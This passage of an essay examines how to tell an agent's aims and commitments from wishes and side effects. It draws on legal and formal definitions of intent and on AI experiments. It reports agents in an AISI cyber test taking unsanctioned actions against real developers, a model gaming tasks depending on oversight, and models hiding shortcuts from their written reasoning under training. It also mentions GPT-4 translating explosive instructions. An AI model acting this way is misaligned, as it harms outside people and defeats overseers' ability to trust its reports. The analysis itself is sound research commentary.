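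A faulty agent can also look like a determined one. In Cano Córdoba's example, a car misreads 30 on speed-limit signs as 80, so it accelerates where it should slow down. It seems to be speeding on purpose, but an observer who knew that it believed the limit was 80 would see that it was trying to obey the signs.

### Commitment to an outcome and to a future act

Cano Córdoba defines an agent as committed to an outcome if, from some moment on, its quotient stays above a high threshold whenever the outcome is neither nearly impossible nor nearly certain. This definition resembles Cohen and Levesque's persistent goal, but uses probabilities in place of the agent's beliefs.

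The definition is too easy to satisfy because "some moment" can be the last one. Once the car has hit the pedestrian, the collision is certain, and any driver meets the condition. Even the cautious driver would therefore count as committed to a collision it ended up in. An observer would have to add a requirement that the quotient stayed high for some time before the collision.

A more basic difficulty is that the simulated drivers have no memory. Each chooses its action from the current situation alone, as the desire-driven agent did in the restaurant game, so none can stick to a choice *because* it has already made it. A persistently high quotient shows that the driver acts at every step as if it preferred a collision, but not that it decided on one and then stopped reconsidering. Cano Córdoba explains how to extend the method to agents with memory. Even then, a lasting preference and a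 decision would have the same quotient if they produced the same movements.

Ashton starts from criminal law and lists conditions that a definition of intent for algorithms should meet. One is performance, which means the agent has to act. In Ashton's view, someone who plans to buy a lottery ticket but hasn't bought one doesn't yet intend to win, because without an act nothing distinguishes an intention from a daydream. Another condition is commitment, which distinguishes an intention about the future from a mere plan.

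The performance condition is stricter than the everyday concept, since Brian could decide today to propose next month and do nothing about it yet. Ashton covers such cases with a separate definition of *ulterior intent*, an intention about a later act. An agent has ulterior intent to bring about a result by a certain act if two conditions hold:

- the agent can foresee a later situation in which it would intend that result through that act;
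- the agent is already committed to performing the act if that situation arises.

Ashton thinks commitment may be easier to prove for an algorithm than for a person, because an algorithm that has stopped learning follows a fixed policy. Ashton acknowledges the odd consequence that a system could already be guilty of an attempt on the day of its release, if its policy would lead it to commit a crime intentionally in some foreseeable situation.

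A fixed policy settles what an agent will do in each situation, but the agent may still not have decided on a goal. The desire-driven program in the restaurant game also followed a fixed policy, under which it usually turned round when the other restaurant became closer. By Ashton's reasoning, the program was committed to turning round in that situation, although it was never committed to either restaurant.

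### Aims, risks and side effects

An observer needs to know whether an agent is aiming at an outcome before asking whether the agent has settled on it. Under Ashton's definition of direct intent, the agent must have been able to act otherwise, to recognize the result and to foresee causing it. It must also have aimed at the result, but an observer may infer this aim whenever another available action would have been less likely to produce the result. This rule is far too broad, because it implies that anyone who drives to work aims to crash, since they accept a small risk of a crash that they could have avoided by staying at home.

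The intention quotient has a similar weakness. Suppose a robot fetches coffee, and its only route to the kitchen goes past a sleeping dog that always wakes up. The robot wakes the dog as reliably as a robot built to wake dogs would, so its quotient for waking the dog is 1.

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, separate aims from side effects by asking what the agent would do if the outcome were going to happen anyway. In their example, Alice waters her plants. If the plants were certain to grow without water, she would stop, so she waters them in order to make them grow. In simplified form, an agent that does *a* intends to cause an outcome if there is some alternative *b* for which

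expected utility of *a* ≤ expected utility of *b* with the outcome guaranteed

and guaranteeing any smaller part of the outcome would not be enough. The robot passes this test for the coffee, since it could stay where it was if the coffee were certain to arrive. It fails the test for the dog, because it would still go to the kitchen if something else were going to wake the dog.

An observer who doesn't know the agent's utilities can guarantee the outcome and see whether the agent's behaviour changes. If it does, the outcome was part of the agent's reason for acting. Ward and colleagues prove that this test agrees with the original definition under strong assumptions, chiefly that the agent finds the best course of action however its surroundings change.

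A video game called CoinRun provides a clear example. Researchers trained a program to reach a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they put the coin directly in front of the program, it ran on to the end anyway, so it had not been aiming for the coin. Another program, trained with coins in many places, did not head for the end in the same test. The two programs would look the same to someone who watched only the original levels.

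Ward and colleagues also tried the test on GPT-4, then a leading language model. They instructed it to get a user to say "banana", and it began hinting at a long yellow fruit. It gave no hints if the user had already mentioned a banana, but it still hinted at the banana if the user had mentioned an apple.

The test is less reliable when the new information changes more than the outcome. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused once the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken at face value, the refusal implies that GPT-4 had translated the text to teach the user. Ward and colleagues suggest that the added sentence may have made GPT-4 recognize the text's subject, in which case the test gives the wrong answer. If GPT-4 had already recognized the subject, and the sentence made it give more weight to avoiding harm than to being helpful, they allow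 that teaching the user may have been intentional.

The test identifies the aim behind an action, and Ward and colleagues distinguish that aim from an intention for the future. An agent that pursues whatever it most wants at each step can pass the test without ever having decided anything.

### What a language model writes about its goals

A person's statement of intention is useful evidence partly because the person may have to answer for it later. A language model that writes "I will finish this" often has no reputation at stake, and its statements of intention depend heavily on the prompt. In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) argues that a model trained to predict text can infer the goals and beliefs of the text's likely author, and that these inferences influence how it continues the text. A prompt that reads like the diary of a determined person should therefore produce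 determined sentences. If a model writes "I have decided" nine times out of ten whether or not it will follow through, the statement has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is no evidence that the model will follow through.

A model's statements about an act can also differ from what it does. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well AI agents can carry out cyberattacks. Its *Incident Report* (August 2026) describes tests in which agents had open internet access and some safety filters were off. In 122 attempts at two challenges, AISI found 19 cases in which agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet, including action directed at real people. In the most serious case, an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack a real software project.

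AISI later examined why the model did this, in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026). An observer who only asked a model whether such an attack would be harmful could be wrong about what it would do, because a model could call the attack harmful and still carry it out. Similarly, many people in Dunning's review predicted that they would buy a charity daffodil and then didn't.

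The model's beliefs also matter. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, the model wrote in its reasoning during the original incident that the website was probably real, but it apparently took the developers to be part of the test. If so, it may have been trying to solve the challenge without meaning to attack outsiders. Researchers could check this by telling a model that the developers are real people with no part in the test. If it attacked only because it thought they were part of the test, it should then attack less often, provided it believes the researchers. According to AISI's technical paper, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, it is uncertain how far the model recognized that it was acting against real people.

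Many models write out a chain of reasoning before they act, while Lisa has no such record of Brian's reasoning. This text may still not give an observer what Malle and Knobe's second criterion requires, because it may leave out whatever actually led to the act. Training could make this worse. If developers penalize a model for the shortcuts it discusses in its written reasoning, it may learn to stop mentioning them but keep taking them.

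If training makes a model mention fewer of the shortcuts it is about to take, the absence of a mention becomes weaker evidence that it won't take one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model mentions 80 percent of the shortcuts it is about to take and never mentions one it won't take. If its reasoning doesn't mention a shortcut, the odds that it will take one fall by 80 percent. If training reduces the share it mentions to 30 percent, the absence of a mention lowers the odds by only 30 percent. An observer who didn't know about the training would be far too confident that the model won't take a shortcut.

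### Testing whether a choice persists

The content criterion doesn't help much with language models either. GPT-4's goal was for the *user* to say "banana", which meets the criterion only if we read it so loosely that almost any goal would pass. The remaining criterion is commitment, particularly whether the model keeps to a choice when circumstances change.

Researchers can test this in a way that would be impossible with Brian. They could let a model choose between two equally good tasks, then make the task it rejected slightly more attractive and see whether the model switches. They could also give a second copy of the model the same two tasks at the same stage, but without any record of having chosen. Both copies have the same underlying preferences, so if the first stays with its task more often than the second picks that task, the record of the earlier choice must have made a difference.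 To rule out that the first choice reflected some passing difference between the copies, the researchers could write the record themselves and pick the "chosen" task at random.

Persistence in this experiment could come from something like a decision or from patterns in human writing. The record is text, and if Andreas is right, a model may continue with a task because people who write "I have chosen this one" usually do. Changing the wording would help to separate the two explanations. If the model persists after "I have chosen this one" but not after "I'll go with this one", it is probably responding to the phrase. The size of the obstacle also matters, since a sensible planner should put up with a small setback and reconsider after a large one.

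The 2026 investigation *why do models task game* studied models that game tasks, roughly by getting credit without doing what the user wanted, and changed their circumstances to see how they responded. Gaming a task could be a crude habit or a mistaken attempt to do what the user wanted. A crude habit would not vary with the circumstances, but whether DeepSeek v4 Pro gamed a task depended on its beliefs about oversight, how capable it thought the grader was, and whether partial success earned points.

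If a model games the task only when it expects this to pay off, that is good evidence of an aim in Ward and colleagues' sense. It is not evidence of a decision, and may even count against one, because the model is behaving much like the desire-driven agent, which recalculates at every step. A model that had decided to game the task should have continued through at least some changes in the odds.

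Some behavior in the AISI tests looks more like planning. In one run, according to iTnews, an agent left written instructions for other agents taking the same test on how to coordinate. Bratman thinks people form intentions partly to make such coordination possible. But an agent with no settled plan might also leave instructions if that seemed the most useful next step.

AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 attempts, so most attempts contained none. This suggests asking whether an agent settled on a goal during a particular run, as well as whether the model has that goal in general. Brian's decision to propose normally lasts overnight, but a new run of a model may start with no record of what the agent was trying to do in an earlier one.

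### Objections to talk of AI intentions

Some researchers doubt that words like "intend" should be applied to AI systems. Ward and colleagues mention Murray Shanahan's warning against applying "believes", "knows" and "intends" to them, and a study of lying by language models that leaves intent out of its definition because the concept isn't clearly defined for such models. Summerfield and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, object to much of the research on whether AI systems scheme, that is, secretly pursue goals their developers don't want. They compare this research with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language, which relied too much on anecdotes, read human traits into the animals and lacked a strong theory.

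The comparison is fair for some of this evidence, since the GPT-4 examples are single exchanges and the most serious AISI case comes from a single run. The criticism applies less to experiments that change one fact at a time, because their results can be evidence against a supposed aim, as they were for the first CoinRun program.

The complaint about theory is harder to answer. By Ward and colleagues' behavioural test, a thermostat intends to warm a room, because it stops heating if something else has already warmed the room. They accept that the test covers a very broad range of systems, and say it is more appropriate the better a system fits the model of a rational agent. They say it is unclear whether language models fit well enough.

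Ashton argues that intent probably doesn't require a human mind. New Caledonian crows bend wire into hooks to reach food, and a swarm of bees compares possible nest sites before agreeing on one. The law already recognizes that companies can commit crimes, though Ashton concedes that they at least consist of people who have intentions.

An observer can often set this dispute aside for practical purposes. The developers of a software project under attack need to know whether the agent will try again if they reject its code. Its past responses to obstacles help them predict that, whether or not it has real intentions.

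### When the user may only be wishing

AI systems also have to act as observers. Suppose Brian tells a digital assistant that he would love to propose to Lisa in Lisbon on her birthday. The assistant should probably look for flights and a restaurant if he has decided, but booking anything would be a mistake if he is daydreaming.

An assistant that took "want" to express only a wish would ignore many firm instructions. In Malle and Knobe's midnight experiment, nearly all students chose "want" when the speaker insisted that *someone else* be back on time. A user's instructions are also about someone else's action, the assistant's. Brian may say "I want you to book the flights" after firmly deciding to go, because "I intend you to book the flights" would sound strange.

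In *How Systems Treat Intent*, Ram, Kumaran and colleagues (2026) examined whether existing systems distinguish a wish from a decision. They searched the ACM Digital Library, a database of computing research, for papers on interactive systems published in eleven leading venues between January 2016 and August 2026. Two researchers independently screened the titles and abstracts of 1,352 papers and excluded the 977 that both rejected. They read the other 375 in full, dropped 182 and added five they already knew of, leaving 198.

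The researchers then classified how the system in each paper treats what the user wants. One of their six categories was commitment. The user's input is a *desire* if the system may weigh it against other things or satisfy only part of it, and an *intention* if the system is supposed to carry it out. Two researchers independently classified 50 randomly chosen papers, discussed their differences and classified them again. They then divided the remaining papers between them, so most papers in the corpus were classified by only one person.

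Almost none of the systems distinguished degrees of commitment. They acted on whatever the user communicated, whether a passing idea or a settled plan. The researchers give no exact count, and they had so few examples that they describe what the two categories would involve instead of listing how systems handle them.

The corpus covers tools for open-ended work such as writing, coding and design, where it may be reasonable to ignore how committed a user is to an idea. If someone wonders aloud about a blue background and a drawing program makes one, they can undo it with a click. The review excluded systems for monitoring or operational control, so it provides little evidence about how agents that spend money or send messages treat a user's wishes.

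Two other categories in the review are easy to confuse with commitment, and one is how much the user has left unspecified. Brian could describe the beach, the music and the wording of his proposal without having decided to go, or he could be set on Lisbon and not care about the hotel. Bratman would expect the second case, since people often commit to an end before they have worked out the means. An assistant therefore shouldn't treat the amount of detail in a request as proof of whether the user has decided.

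The other is how directly the user has expressed what they want. Some systems infer it from behaviour and attach a degree of confidence to the inference. GUM, one system in the review, watches what people do on their computers and keeps revising its estimates of what they want. Such a system might be 95 percent confident that Brian is interested in Lisbon, but that doesn't mean he is 95 percent committed to going. Ram and colleagues point out that a system can be very confident about an idea that the user is only trying out.

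### Before an agent buys or sends something

The difference between a wish and a decision matters much more once an agent can take steps that the user can't undo. An assistant then has to consider the harm that acting on a wish could do, as the jury and the clinician did, but it can also stop and ask the user.

Let *p* be the probability that the user has decided. Acting on a mere wish costs *F*, failing to act on a decision costs *M*, and asking costs *c* in time and attention. If the user always answers correctly, the average costs are:

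| What the assistant does | Average cost |
|---|---|
| Acts | (1 − p) × F |
| Waits | p × M |
| Asks | c |

Asking is best when *c* is smaller than both of the other losses, that is, when *p* lies between c / M and 1 − c / F.

Suppose the flights to Lisbon cost £400 and are non-refundable, waiting would cost Brian £20 because the fare will rise, and answering a question takes attention he values at £1. The assistant should ask whenever the probability that he has decided is between 0.05 and 0.9975, which covers nearly every realistic case. With a shopping list, wrongly adding or leaving out a pint of milk might cost him 50p. The assistant should never ask in that case, because the attention is worth more to him than either mistake would cost.

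Real users don't always answer correctly. Someone who has confirmed twenty harmless actions may confirm the next one without reading it. Suppose the assistant thinks it 60 percent likely that Brian has decided, and that if he hasn't, there is a 30 percent chance that he will click "yes" anyway. Asking now costs

1 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 400 = £49

on average, compared with £12 for waiting. The assistant would do better not to raise the matter and to let Brian come back to it. With these invented figures, asking is better than waiting only if undecided users click "yes" less than about 7 percent of the time. An agent that asks about every trivial step may push that figure up and so weaken the confirmation that matters most.

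Some mistakes also do harm beyond the money lost. If the assistant emails Lisa's parents about an engagement that Brian has only imagined, he can't undo the email.

In their review, Ram and colleagues found several systems that ask for confirmation. One of them, DiLogics, automates tasks on websites and checks with the user when it is unsure which action they meant. Without asking, the system could not tell a correct guess from a wrong one. The review describes how systems ask, but it doesn't measure how many unwanted actions their questions prevent.

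These questions also usually check whether the system has understood the request, not whether the user has decided. If the assistant asks "Did you mean the Friday flight?", Brian can truthfully say yes while still only wishing he could go. "Shall I buy it now? You won't be able to get your money back" is a better question because it asks him to commit and tells him what he would be giving up.

Asking can also change the state the assistant is trying to detect. Ram and colleagues cite work on "induced" intents, in which users come to regard a system's suggestion as their own idea. An assistant that keeps proposing flights to Lisbon might turn Brian's wish into a decision. If it then concluded that he had decided, it would be right only because it had persuaded him. Few systems record which ideas came from the user and which from the system, so Brian and the assistant might both fail to notice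 the persuasion.

Ram and colleagues suggest that systems could preview an action when the user's intention is weakly held and carry it out only when the intention is strongly held. Users could also mark a plan as provisional, or commit to some parts and leave others open. Brian could then let the assistant reserve a table, since he can cancel without charge, but tell it not to buy the flights until he says so.
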